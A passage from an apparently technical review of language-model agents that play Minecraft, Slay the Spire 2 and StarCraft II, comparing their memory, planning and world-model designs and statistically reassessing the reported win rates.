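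The size of the benefit also depends on the starting point. In this test, success on diamond tasks rose from 9.0 to 15.8 percent. In a separate experiment with a different protocol, agents succeeded on diamond tasks 2.9 percent of the time with an empty memory and 17.6 percent of the time after practising on a mixture of easier and diamond tasks. The final rates are similar, but success less than doubled in the first experiment and was about six times as high in the second.

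Under the same controller and limits, MineEvolve outperformed Optimus-1 on hard tasks by 5.1 to 8.9 percentage points with all five language models tested as planners. With GPT-5.5, MineEvolve scored 40.2 percent and Optimus-1 scored 31.4 percent. On easier tasks, the lead was at most 2.2 points. *MineEvolve* reports no margins of error, but a lead with all five planners is unlikely to be due to chance.

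### How many games a comparison needs

In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure layers of memory separately in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of monsters. A single defeat ends the run, and people win about 16 percent of runs at the lowest difficulty. The harness writes a new prompt for each decision from up to five layers: fixed instructions, the format for that kind of decision, game rules, summaries of past runs, and strategic skills, each with a trigger. Because the prompt contains no running transcript, the researchers can remove one layer without changing the others.

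Each version played ten games at the lowest difficulty using Gemini 3.1 Pro. A win scores 100, and any other result is scored by how far the agent got.

| Version | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no memory | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no memory | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt, skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
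| Skills written by people, plus summaries of past runs | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

Going from three wins to six looks like a large improvement. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. Suppose that the skills make no difference, so that the same nine of the 20 games would have been wins in any case. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 games are wins. The test counts those that divide the wins between the two groups at least as unevenly as three and six:

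$$p = \frac{2\left[\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}\right]}{\binom{20}{9}} = \frac{2\,(10+450+5400+25200)}{167960} \approx 0.37$$

A difference this large would therefore appear in more than a third of such experiments even if skills had no effect. With ten games per version, the better one would have needed nine wins to the other's three to bring $p$ below the usual 0.05. Cheng and colleagues report the same value and call the result directional, not statistically decisive.

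The number of games that would settle the question depends on the true win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

games, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. For 30 and 60 percent this gives 42 games per version, or 49 with a correction that makes the formula fit Fisher's test better.

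Even that would not isolate the effect of the skills, because the version with three wins also had a simpler prompt. The version with the full prompt and no skills won four games, so the skills account for a difference of two. If the true win rates are 40 and 60 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 100 games per version. A game typically lasts 80 minutes, so that would take roughly 270 hours of play in total.

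Researchers sometimes test trained agents on far more games. *AlphaDefect* (2026), which presents an expert-level AI for Slay the Spire 2, cites agents for the original game that played 12,800 test games. With that many games, the standard error of their 8.05 percent win rate is about a quarter of a percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues report that a memory of past plans raised their agent's success at making a diamond pickaxe from 6.67 to 16.67 percent. With 30 runs per condition, that is two successes against five, and the same calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.42. Their evidence is stronger on another task in the same ablation, where success rose from 43.33 to 76.67 percent, a difference of more than 2.5 standard errors.

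### EpicStar and a bot's victories

*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026; first published as a workshop paper in 2025) applies experience memory to whole StarCraft II matches. Its agent, EpicStar, plays Protoss against the built-in Zerg opponent. The agent's memory holds the game time, observation and action taken for each of 4,592 moments from five matches. A bot with hand-written rules won those matches, so the memory doesn't come from the language model's own play.

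At each step, the harness finds stored moments from the same point in the match and ranks them by how much they differ from the present:

$$D = 0.5\,D_{\text{item}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{value}}$$

$D_{\text{item}}$ counts the entries in the observation that differ, and $D_{\text{value}}$ counts the numbers that differ. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1. EpicStar carries out the action from the closest match. Periodically, the language model receives recent observations (the working memory) and a description of the strategy behind the retrieved moments, and proposes actions. These actions wait in a queue until the memory returns an empty action.

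Wu and Hu compare EpicStar with Chain of Summarization, an earlier agent that condenses its recent observations before each decision. EpicStar played 40 matches in each condition, except with GPT-4-Turbo, where it played 20.

| Opponent | Model | Chain of Summarization | EpicStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv5 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Lv5 | GPT-4-Turbo | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Lv5 | GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 67.5% |
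| Lv5 | GPT-4o | not tested | 65.0% |
| Lv6 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Lv6 | GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 30.0% |
| Lv6 | GPT-4o | not tested | 27.5% |

These results are weak evidence that memory raised the win rate. Wu and Hu copied the baseline figures from the older paper, while EpicStar played on newer maps and with more flexible attack and defence commands. The largest gap with the same model is for GPT-4-Turbo at Lv5. Even if the baseline also played 20 matches under identical conditions, 12 wins against 15 gives a $p$ of 0.50. Wu and Hu did not test EpicStar without its experience memory because they said this would be much the same as Chain of Summarization.

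A more revealing ablation removes the language model's own proposals. In the published algorithm, the model chooses actions only through these proposals, so without them EpicStar replays the bot's decisions. It still won 60 percent of matches at Lv5 and 17.5 percent at Lv6, compared with 67.5 and 30 percent for the full agent with GPT-4o-mini. Most of EpicStar's strength at Lv5 therefore seems to come from the bot. Out of 40 matches at each level, the full agent won three more at Lv5 and five more at Lv6, differences that chance could explain.

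The agent won 12 of 40 matches at Lv6, but only 5 of 40 without the step that passes information between its two memories. This is the largest effect in the ablation ($p \approx 0.10$).

Replaying good decisions does at least save tokens. EpicStar used about 75,000 per match, compared with about 518,000 for Chain of Summarization. But replaying depends on the new match resembling an old one. At Lv6, both reduced versions won almost no matches against opponents that attack early or at a carefully chosen moment, and the full agent won only one match in eight against each type of opponent.

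### How memory can make an agent worse

Some memories are already wrong when an agent stores them. One MFM agent noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to return for food. When it enlarged the stored screenshot, it saw that the animal was a wolf, corrected the note and looked for food elsewhere. A text-only memory would have kept the error. *EMemBench* identifies another common mistake: agents count attempts as successes, for example by treating every swing at a tree as a piece of wood collected.

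MineEvolve checks entries before storing them. An entry must be complete, have a trigger that the harness can match to the game's state, contain steps that the controller can carry out, and not contradict a high-confidence entry. The check also rejects vague advice such as "try again". Removing these checks and the merging of similar entries lowered success in all four groups of hard tasks. Cheng and colleagues' agent proposes new skills after losing fights. It tests each candidate on three resampled decisions, where the skill must help in at least two and harm in none, and a second filter compares it with existing skills. Most candidates are rejected or merged.

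Other memories are accurate when written but later become false. In the MFM experiments, death undoes the agent's changes to the world but leaves its memory intact. A note that a bridge crosses the lava is then false, while a note about where the diamonds are becomes true again because the diamonds the agent mined are back. Stored procedures can stay useful despite these changes. One agent wrote a bridge-building script in one life and used it nine times in the next without losing any health.

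A faulty procedure can persist in the same way. One inherited script had caused a death in lava in an earlier life by releasing the key that keeps the character from walking off edges. The agent traced the death to the script and disabled it. Zhou and colleagues' agent instead replaces an old memory when it stores a sufficiently similar new one. This keeps the store small and recent, but the agent can't go back to the original evidence if the new entry is wrong.

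These are single cases or general safeguards. None of these experiments properly measures the fourth premise. That would require changing something in the game, such as a recipe or the location of an ore, after the agent has recorded it, and counting how many attempts the agent wastes before it corrects itself.

Irrelevant memories take up space in the prompt. MineEvolve limits how much it retrieves, so with 334 stored entries the model reads only about 1,200 tokens of them. Cheng and colleagues ran two public agents that keep adding to one long transcript. In one run the prompt reached about 500,000 tokens, whereas the game-specific message for their own agent is typically 5,000. Both public agents lost all five of their games. They also differed from Cheng and colleagues' agent in other ways, and one made frequent interface errors, so the long transcripts may not be why they lost.

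A correct memory may also suit one model better than another. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the skills and summaries from Gemini's games and ran five games per condition. With the memory, Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game with or without the memory. DeepSeek's 18 percent drop is one of the few measured cases of harm in actual play, but the 95% interval for its score with memory (21.7 to 45.9) includes its score without memory.

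## Planning a whole match or a long crafting task

EpicStar could replay a bot's decisions only while the new match resembled an old one. In an unfamiliar situation an agent has to plan, that is, choose its sub-goals or commitments before acting. Papers on game agents use the word more loosely, for four different activities:

| Activity | What the agent produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a goal | An ordered list of sub-goals | DEPS (Minecraft) |
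| Summarising the situation | A short account of what is happening | Chain of Summarization (StarCraft II) |
| Keeping a commitment | A stored decision that guides later choices | MASMP (StarCraft II) |
| Simulating consequences | A forecast of what an action will lead to | StarWM (StarCraft II) |

Only splitting a goal and keeping a commitment meet the definition of planning. A summary or a forecast gives the model better information, but the model can still choose one action at a time. A planning component that only summarizes or forecasts can therefore help an agent win more matches without giving it a plan.

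### Splitting a goal into sub-goals

Crafting tasks are easy to split into sub-tasks because the recipes fix most of the order, and Optimus-1's planner splits them this way. The difficulty is their length, because each extra step is another chance for a mistake, as with long chains of skills. *StructAgent* (2026) counts at most five sub-tasks for a wooden item in Minecraft, about 11 for an iron one and about 13 for gold or redstone.

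Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, therefore had the model repair its plan during the task. In their agent, DEPS, a language model writes a full plan, and a separately trained controller carries out the sub-goals. When one fails, software describes the agent's inventory and surroundings in words, using the game's own data. The language model explains the failure (for example, the sub-goal needs an iron pickaxe and the plan never made one) and then writes a new plan:

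$$d_t = f_{\text{DESC}}(s_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = f_{\text{EX}}(d_t), \qquad P_t = f_{\text{LM}}(p_{t-1}, d_t, e_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the description, $e_t$ the explanation, $p_{t-1}$ the prompt so far and $P_t$ the revised plan.

The "select" step deals with sub-goals that the agent can do in any order, or that are alternative routes to the same thing. Any tree gives wood, but a savanna has acacias and no oaks. A small neural network, trained on records of past play, predicts how many steps $\mu(g, s_t)$ each sub-goal $g$ would take from the current state. The selector then picks one with probability

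$$f(g \mid s_t, P_t) = \frac{e^{-\mu(g, s_t)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-\mu(g', s_t)}}$$

so it picks a sub-goal that is two steps nearer about seven times as often. The order can decide whether the plan works at all, because a sheep that is nearby now may be gone once the agent has fetched its wood.

On 71 Minecraft tasks, DEPS had nearly twice the overall success rate of earlier language-model planners that used the same controller. It could also obtain a diamond, though rarely.

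Later work has concentrated on what DEPS left out. DEPS revises its current plan after a failure but keeps nothing for the next attempt. *MineEvolve* addresses this by storing remedies. *WISE* gives the example of an agent that is walking to a tree when it meets a cow it will need for a later sub-goal. DEPS could take that opportunity only if its current plan already listed both sub-goals as ready to start.

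### Summarising a match

No recipe leads to victory in StarCraft II, so the first language-model agents for whole matches relied on describing the situation well. Ma, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, built TextStarCraft II, an environment that turns the game into text, and a method called Chain of Summarization. The method handles $K$ observations at a time:

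$$\hat{o}_i = \text{SSF}(o_i), \qquad \sigma = \text{SMF}(\hat{o}_1, \ldots, \hat{o}_K), \qquad \upsilon = \text{CoT}(\sigma), \qquad (a_1, \ldots, a_K) = \text{Ex}(\upsilon)$$

SSF shortens each observation to its key facts, using simple rules in most of the experiments. SMF combines the shortened observations into a summary $\sigma$ of the whole period. The model then uses the summary to assess the stage of the match, its own economy and the enemy's likely strategy, and to decide what to do next. Ex extracts $K$ actions from the model's answer and queues them, so the agent needs only one round of reasoning for every $K$ actions.

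The agent's reasoning can be sensible. Five minutes into one match, it saw a Roach Warren, the building that lets a Zerg player produce armoured ground units called Roaches. It inferred that an early attack was likely and ordered defensive buildings. But Ma and colleagues describe no step that passes this analysis to the next round. They even prompt the model to infer its own side's strategy from the latest summaries, so it can abandon what it had begun if it infers a different strategy the next time.

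Each model played 20 matches as Protoss against a Zerg opponent at Lv5. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 won slightly more than half, and Wu and Hu later used these results as EpicStar's baseline. Gemini Pro, GLM-4 and Claude 2.1 won between three and five each. Scripts controlled the units and placed the buildings in every match, so the results measure how well a model chooses what to build and when to attack. An agent that also had to aim and retreat would probably have done worse.

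It is also unclear how much the summaries contributed, because Ma and colleagues did not test the agent without them. They compared two prompts for GPT-3.5. In the simpler one, they asked the model for an overview of the match and both sides' strategies. In the longer one, they also asked about units, economy and technology, and then for specific suggestions and decisions. With the longer prompt, the win rate rose from 12.5 to 84 percent at Lv4 and from 0 to 50 percent at Lv5. Both prompts were used with summaries, so the improvement came from telling the model what to consider.

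Models can win some matches by imitating a good routine, without explicit reasoning. Ma and colleagues trained small open models on records of GPT-3.5's play, with the reasoning removed. A model with 1.8 billion parameters won 8 of 20 matches at Lv5, mostly by mass-producing one kind of unit, the Stalker. Models trained on all the records won 28 of 100 matches at Lv5, while models trained only on the wins that made the best use of the available population limit won 54 of 100, a difference of almost four standard errors.

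The trained 1.8-billion-parameter model also played against people, which is rare in this field. It won all ten matches against a beginner, five of ten against a player in the Gold league, and none against a Grandmaster or a professional. Placing the model at Gold level is a rough estimate, because it faced only one person at each rank.

### Keeping a commitment

An agent without a stored strategy tends to buy whatever its resources allow. Qi, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-Augmented State Machine Prompting*, call this greedy decision-making and try to prevent it with a method called MASMP. One of its two parts is a state machine, a scheme long used in video games in which a character is always in one of a few named states and fixed conditions move it to another. Qi and colleagues write theirs in ordinary language inside the prompt. It lists states such as "aggressive" and "defensive",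 the conditions for switching between them, and the actions for each. The conditions can be loose ("when resources exceed threshold"), so the model has to interpret them.

The other part is a small memory of strategic variables, such as the current tactic and the unit type that has priority. After every answer the harness finds these variables in the text, stores them, and puts them in the next prompt:

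$$(s_t, a_t) \sim \text{LLM}(o_t, M_{t-1}, \text{prompt}_{\text{sm}}), \qquad M_t = \text{Update}(M_{t-1}, s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the strategic state, $a_t$ the actions and $M_t$ the memory. The model can still change its mind, but now it has to decide whether to keep an existing strategy instead of inventing one each time. In one match, the agent switched from defence to attack once its army was the stronger, stayed on the attack at the next step, and retreated when it saw enemy reinforcements arriving.

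With DeepSeek-V3 as its model, MASMP won every match up to Lv5, 80 percent at Lv6 and 60 percent at Lv7. The baseline, which had neither the state machine nor the memory, won none at Lv6 or Lv7. The difference between their armies was also consistent with MASMP saving up for better units. Seven minutes into a match, MASMP had produced an average of 18.3 advanced units, or 40 percent of its total, and the baseline 8.4, or 20 percent. These figures imply totals of about 46 and 43 units, so MASMP produced more advanced units without producing fewer units overall.

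Qi and colleagues don't report how many matches they played, which makes the win rates hard to assess. Rates of 80 and 60 percent could each come from as few as five matches. At Lv7, six wins in ten against none in ten would be strong evidence of an improvement (Fisher's exact test, $p \approx 0.01$), but three in five against none in five would not ($p \approx 0.17$). They also switched on the environment's "easy" modes for building and control, which automate part of the work.

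They also did not test the state machine and the memory separately. People wrote the states, conditions and matching actions, so the prompt contains much strategic advice that the baseline lacked. The agent might have won many of these matches with that advice alone. Testing the memory would require giving both agents the same state machine and letting only one see its previous state.

A model can depart from a strategy stored in its prompt, for example by spending money it was meant to save. JEV-Star, a later system by Ma and colleagues, enforces the strategy by hiding lower-priority purchases while the agent saves for a new base. It won both its Lv7 matches, but no ablation measures how much the planner contributed.

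### Dividing the planning among several models

Two systems from 2025 split planning between models. HIMA, by Ahn and colleagues, divides it by strategy. They sorted records of professional matches into three groups per race according to the units the player had built, then trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model on each group. One model might favour flying units and another a strong ground army. Each proposes everything to build over the next three minutes, with reasons.

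GPT-4o-mini then acts as the Strategic Planner. It looks for points of agreement among the advisers, resolves their conflicts by comparing their reasons, and sorts the resulting actions into immediate, short-term and long-term. If an action fails, the planner's next prompt includes the failure. If more than ten enemy units appear, the harness discards the plan and asks the advisers for new plans.

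At Lv7, HIMA did best as Protoss against Zerg, winning 82 percent of its games. As Protoss it won 68 percent against Terran and 48 percent against Protoss. As Zerg or Terran it won at most 14 percent against any opponent. Protoss needs the least fine control, so the 82 percent is probably partly due to how well scripted soldiers suit that race.

Ahn and colleagues also compared simpler versions, all as Protoss against Zerg:

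| Version | Lv5 | Lv6 | Lv7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B adviser, no planner | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| One 7B adviser with planner | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Three 1.5B advisers with planner | 92% | 84% | 82% |

The single-adviser versions played 20 matches per level and the full system played 50. Adding a planner to a single adviser gained one extra win in 20 at Lv7, which is too few to be evidence of an effect. The large gain came with three advisers, but it also depended on how the training matches were grouped. When Ahn and colleagues grouped them by opening strategy instead of by units, three advisers and a planner won no matches at Lv7. When they grouped them by how quickly the player advanced, the system won 40 percent. So the planner could do little with poor proposals, and the knowledge of what to build came mostly from professional players.

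They also varied how far ahead the advisers planned. Plans of three to four minutes worked best. One-minute plans needed more model calls without winning more matches, and very long plans left the agent unable to respond to threats. But the agent rarely followed a plan to its end. It made 11 rounds of model calls in a typical 20-minute match, or one every 1.8 minutes, so on average it replaced a three-minute plan well before the plan ran out.

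Evidence from outside games also suggests that an agent need not reason before every action. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a study in which agents used software tools to work with data. Agents that wrote a complete plan and changed it only when necessary were as accurate as those that reasoned before each step, and used between a third and half as many tokens. These tasks have no opponent, so they favour long plans more than StarCraft II does.

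*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by level of detail. Its environment, SC2Arena, has no scripts for fighting, so the model must name the units it wants to command. In its agent, StarEvolve, a planner gives orders in words, such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor translates each one into a precise command with unit numbers and coordinates. The planner's verifier, a language model, checks each order against expert rules. The executor's verifier checks that each command is correctly written and possible, and that the player has enough resources for it. Each verifier sends back what it rejects with an explanation.

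An ablation at Lv7 shows what each part contributes. Each version used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and played 60 matches, 20 for each race against itself:

| Version | Win rate | Commands the game could execute |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and verifiers | 55% | 48% |
| Verifiers only | 40% | 51% |
| Planner only | 37% | 19% |
| Neither | 2% | 21% |

The verifiers more than doubled the share of valid commands. The planner didn't change that share but still raised the win rate, so it must have improved the choice of commands. With neither component, the agent won 1 match in 60. Adding only the planner raised this to 22, which chance can't explain, and adding only the verifiers raised it to 24, so either was enough to make the agent competitive. Using both raised it to 33, but the gain over verifiers alone is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors.

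Shen and colleagues then trained the model on winning matches. To select good examples, they scored each action by how much the agent's position improved over the next 20 steps, or 30 seconds:

$$\text{score}(a_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.95^k \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left( V_m(o_{t+k}) - V_m(o_t) \right)$$

The measures $V_m$ include the value of all units and buildings, the size of the army and the number of workers. A new base counts for the resources spent on it, but not for the income it brings minutes later. Training raised the win rate at Lv7 from 55 to 73 percent and the share of valid commands from 48 to 85 percent. Shen and colleagues call this self-improvement, but they also describe their data as distilled from stronger models such as DeepSeek, so the agent may not have learned only from its own play.

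The StarEvolve paper compares its agent with Chain of Summarization, with both playing Protoss against Zerg. Without training, StarEvolve won 85 percent of 20 matches at Lv7. The 8.33 percent that the paper gives for Chain of Summarization is from Lv6, an error probably caused by inconsistent level names. The paper's Lv6 comparison contains the same mistake. The corrected comparison favours StarEvolve even more, since it faced the harder opponent.

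### Simulating the next five seconds

None of these agents checks what an action will lead to before taking it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, add this step with StarWM, a world model. A world model predicts how a situation will change if the player takes a given action. StarWM works only with what the player can see:

$$\hat{o}_{t+\tau} \sim P_{\mathcal{M}}(o_{t+\tau} \mid o_t, a_{t:t+\tau})$$

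It uses the current observation $o_t$ and the actions planned for the next $\tau$ seconds to predict the observation at the end of that period. In the main experiments, $\tau$ is 5.

Both observations are text with sections on the economy, work in progress, the player's units, the player's buildings, and visible enemies. For training data, Zhang and colleagues had a hand-written bot play 100 matches against the built-in opponent at Lv6 and Lv7, with both sides using varied strategies. They cut the records into overlapping five-second windows to get about 50,000 training examples. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to write the later observation from the earlier one. All the matches were Terran against Terran on one map.

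The complete agent makes each decision in three steps, called generate, simulate and refine:

$$a_{\text{init}} = \pi_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+\tau} = \mathcal{M}_\phi(o_t, a_{\text{init}}), \qquad a_{\text{final}} = \pi_\theta(o_t, a_{\text{init}}, \hat{o}_{t+\tau})$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ that plays the match proposes an action, and StarWM, written $\mathcal{M}_\phi$, predicts the result. The playing model then receives its proposal together with the forecast, and can keep the proposal or change it. The agent simulates one proposal, once, and doesn't search through many possible futures as a chess program would.

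Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a supply depot. Every unit uses supply, and a Terran player has to build depots to raise the limit. About a minute into the match, the agent had 145 minerals, two finished depots and 18 spare supply, and it proposed a third depot for 100 minerals. StarWM predicted that after five seconds the agent would have 50 minerals, a depot 23 percent complete and still 18 spare supply. Given this prediction, the agent dropped the depot and trained a worker instead.

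The correction was right, but the model could have made it without a simulation by rechecking the prompt and observation. The original prompt had a rule against building a depot unless spare supply was below 7, which the model hadn't followed. The observation already showed that the command centre, which trains workers, was idle. The forecast of 50 minerals was also probably too low. Paying for the depot leaves 45, so the forecast allows for an income of only 5. Judging by the income in another of the paper's examples, the nine workers mining at the time should have brought in at least 40.

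### Repairing the economy without winning

The ablation at Lv7 measures how much a second look helps. Zhang and colleagues played 20 matches with each version, always using Qwen3-8B as the playing model. They also adapted Chain of Summarization to their environment so that the agent could start with a summary of its last three observations. "Time blocked" is the share of the match the agent spent at its supply limit, and the army column compares the value of enemy units destroyed with the value of the agent's own units lost.

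| Version | Wins | Time blocked | Resources spent | Army value destroyed, as share of lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate only | 0% | 58.7% | 32.8% | 12.3% |
| Generate and refine | 5% | 9.2% | 76.4% | 14.0% |
| With untrained simulator | 10% | 10.0% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| With StarWM | 20% | 5.5% | 82.9% | 20.0% |
| With StarWM and summaries | 35% | 6.1% | 86.9% | 29.4% |
| Summaries only, no refining | 10% | 31.0% | 56.1% | 11.3% |

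Refinement alone corrected most of the economic errors. It accounts for 93 percent of the total reduction in blocked time between the first version and the one with StarWM, and for 87 percent of the increase in spending. But the agent with refinement alone won just one match in 20. Its fighting had hardly improved, and it still lost about seven times as much army value as it destroyed.

The second call also does less than the name "refinement" suggests, because its prompt contains a human-written checklist, with items such as building a depot if spare supply is below 3, expanding if minerals exceed 400, and giving idle buildings something to do. The version without a simulator applies nearly the same checklist to the current observation. The economic improvement therefore shows that a small model plays much better when someone tells it what to check, as GPT-3.5 did with the longer prompt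 in TextStarCraft II. It is weaker evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

Because the checklist stays almost the same, the difference between the second and fourth rows is a fair measure of what the trained simulator adds. But the difference is one win against four, which would arise by chance about a third of the time ($p \approx 0.34$). If the true win rates are 5 and 20 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 75 matches per version. The evidence that adding summaries to StarWM helps is weaker still, with four wins against seven ($p \approx 0.48$). The evidence for the whole combination is better, with seven wins against none ($p \approx 0.008$).

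The steady rise in the army column gives some further support to simulation. A forecast can show that a unit will be dead in five seconds, which the current observation can't, and under the checklist, the model should retreat if its units die without doing much damage. But Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for this measure.

In one comparison, extended to 100 matches per version, Qwen3-8B alone won 5 and the agent with StarWM won 23. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.00037$), but it reflects both the checklist and the simulator, so it doesn't show how much the simulator adds.

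The longer run also reveals a problem with the baseline. In the original 20 matches, only 25 percent of the commands from Qwen3-8B alone were valid. The average over all 100 matches was 49 percent, which implies about 55 percent in the other 80. That gap is more than five standard errors, so some condition probably changed between the two sets of matches, although Zhang and colleagues say they used the same protocol. The ablation therefore overstates how badly the unaided model plays. Refinement still accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over the 100-match baseline, in which the agent was blocked 40 percent of the time.

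With the larger Qwen3-32B as the playing model, the agent's win rate rose from 20 to 50 percent at Lv5, from 25 to 40 percent at Lv6 and from 20 to 50 percent at Lv7. Across the three levels, it won 28 of 60 games instead of 13, a difference of three standard errors. The agent did as well against Lv7 as against Lv5, which suggests that the win rates for individual levels are imprecise. The larger model changed 19 percent of its proposals after seeing the forecast, compared with 33 percent for the smaller one. The larger model's most common correction was to add a supply depot, the opposite of the correction in the example.

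### What the simulator cannot predict

StarWM predicts the player's own side well. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a method that copies the current observation as its prediction. StarWM's average error for the progress of buildings and units under construction was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 24.8 for copying, and its error for minerals was less than half that of copying. Untrained models did little better than copying, and sometimes worse. But much of this part of the game follows simple arithmetic. The simulator's prompt even includes the rule for minerals (add the income, subtract the costs), which ordinary code could apply.

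The enemy is harder to predict. StarWM's error score for the positions of enemy units and buildings was 18.1, slightly worse than the 16.1 for assuming that they stay where they are. Fog hides most of what the opponent does, so several futures fit the same observation. When the agent's units entered unexplored territory near the enemy base, StarWM reasonably predicted defenders there, but this counted as an error when none appeared. Giving StarWM the last three observations instead of one lowered the error only to 17.9. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it needs a longer memory and a way to represent what the opponent might be doing.

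StarWM's five-second forecast is also very short for planning a match. It cannot show whether a second base is worthwhile, so the decision to expand depends on the checklist's threshold of 400 minerals. A version that looked ten seconds ahead was less accurate, though it still predicted its own side better than copying did.

Zhang and colleagues tested the full agent only on the map and match-up used to train StarWM, and only against the built-in opponent. On a second map, they checked the forecasts but played no matches with the agent. Other results suggest that simulation isn't the most effective use of a small model. StarEvolve's planner and verifiers, using the same Qwen3-8B without special training, won 45 percent of 60 matches at Lv6, while the agent with StarWM won 10 percent of 20. The comparison is rough because StarEvolve's figure averages all three races.

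The built-in opponent also chooses from a limited set of styles, so it is easier to anticipate than a person who changes plans to exploit a weakness. HIMA won all ten matches against each of three other language-model agents, including Chain of Summarization. These opponents were weaker than Lv7, so the wins are weak evidence of how well HIMA's plans would work against a strong player. Five seconds is long enough to matter in a battle, where a few shots can decide which units survive, but a battle also depends on the enemy's movements, which StarWM predicts worst.

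## How AVA chooses targets in StarCraft II battles

Twice per second of game time, AVA uses a vision-language model (VLM) to choose which enemy units to attack first. It does not forecast the enemy's movements. The choice of target matters because a damaged unit in StarCraft II shoots as hard as a healthy one. A Marine, the basic Terran soldier, has 45 health and loses 6 to each shot from another Marine, so killing one takes eight shots. Suppose three Marines fight three others, ignoring the agent's own losses. If the agent's Marines all shoot the same enemy, a tactic players call focus fire, they kill one every three volleys, and the enemies fire 3, 6 and 9 shots before dying, or 18 in total. If each Marine shoots a different enemy, all three enemies survive until the eighth volley and fire 24 shots.

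Ma and colleagues test AVA in AVACraft, an environment with 21 small battles between ready-made armies. Fifteen are against the built-in opponent and six are for two players. Several are adapted from SMAC, a reinforcement learning benchmark that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019).

The first version of the AVA paper, from March 2025, reported results for 12 battles with one model, Qwen-VL-Plus. It also claimed that AVA performed about as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning, but reported no tests of such agents. The current version includes a comparison with some of these agents, trained for the paper. It also adds results for GPT-4o on the 12 battles, results for the open Qwen3-VL models and a small study with human raters. The published pseudocode for the agent is the same in both versions.

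### From a screenshot to an order

For each decision, AVA takes the screenshot $I$, the text description $T$ and the list of visible units through six steps:

1. The VLM writes a short tactical plan. The plan names a primary skill, such as "Focus Fire", and explains how to carry it out.
2. The VLM labels the units in the screenshot with their types and positions.
3. The VLM lists the priority targets and gives a reason for each.
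4. The harness looks up facts about these targets in a fixed knowledge base. The facts cover a unit's statistics, what it is strong or weak against, and how professional players use it. The VLM turns them into advice.
5. The VLM assigns roles to the agent's own units, so that they divide the work.
6. Each unit gets an order to attack a particular enemy, move or use an ability. A unit can move to a cell on a 10 × 10 grid or in one of four directions.

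Ma and colleagues write the third step as

$$U_{\text{priority}} = \text{VLM}_{\text{analyze}}(I, T, H, A, Q, S)$$

Here $H$ is the history of recent actions, $A$ the labels from the second step, $Q$ a prompt for a tactical analysis, and $S$ the plan from the first step.

In one battle, five Protoss units of different types faced eight different Terran units. AVA chose a Ghost as a priority target because its abilities threatened the Archon, a Protoss unit that depends heavily on its shields. It also chose a Marine, citing its "low health (45/45)", although the Marine was undamaged. The model seems to have confused a low maximum with damage, but the Marine was still a reasonable target because even a healthy one dies quickly.

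AVA prompts an unmodified VLM to identify which units deserve attention. The word "attentive" in AVA's name is therefore misleading, as is the phrase "specialized self-attention mechanisms" in the March 2025 version, which would normally mean a change to the neural network itself.

It is also unclear how much AVA depends on the screenshot. The unit list already contains the type and position of every visible unit, so the second step mostly recovers information the harness has in exact form. The screenshot can add the shape of the terrain, but Ma and colleagues report that the models often missed chances to use high ground.

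AVA starts every battle with an empty history and the same knowledge base. It therefore has working memory and knowledge memory but no experience memory, so it stores no new skills and learns nothing from one battle to the next.

### Win rates in twelve battles

Using GPT-4o, AVA won 81 percent of its games in 3m, a battle with three Marines on each side. Its average win rate was 30.9 percent over all 12 battles and about 26 percent over the other 11. It never won with six Reapers against eight Zealots (6r_vs_8z) or with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings (2c_vs_64zg).

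Ma and colleagues report 20 games per battle, but an 81 percent win rate over 20 games would be 16.2 wins. Their margins of error fit about 100 games.

The results for two other models show which battles are hard. These are win rates in percent:

| AVA's units | Enemy units | Qwen-VL-Plus, March 2025 | Qwen3-VL-30B, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 3 Marines | 75 | 50 |
| 5 different Protoss units | 8 different Terran units | 75 | 60 |
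| 8 Marines, 2 Siege Tanks | 35 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | 25 | 30 |
| 23 Protoss units, including 6 High Templars | 102 Zerg units | 25 | 20 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 25 | 20 |
| 2 Marines | 1 Zealot | 10 | 15 |
| 3 Stalkers | 3 Zealots | 10 | 15 |
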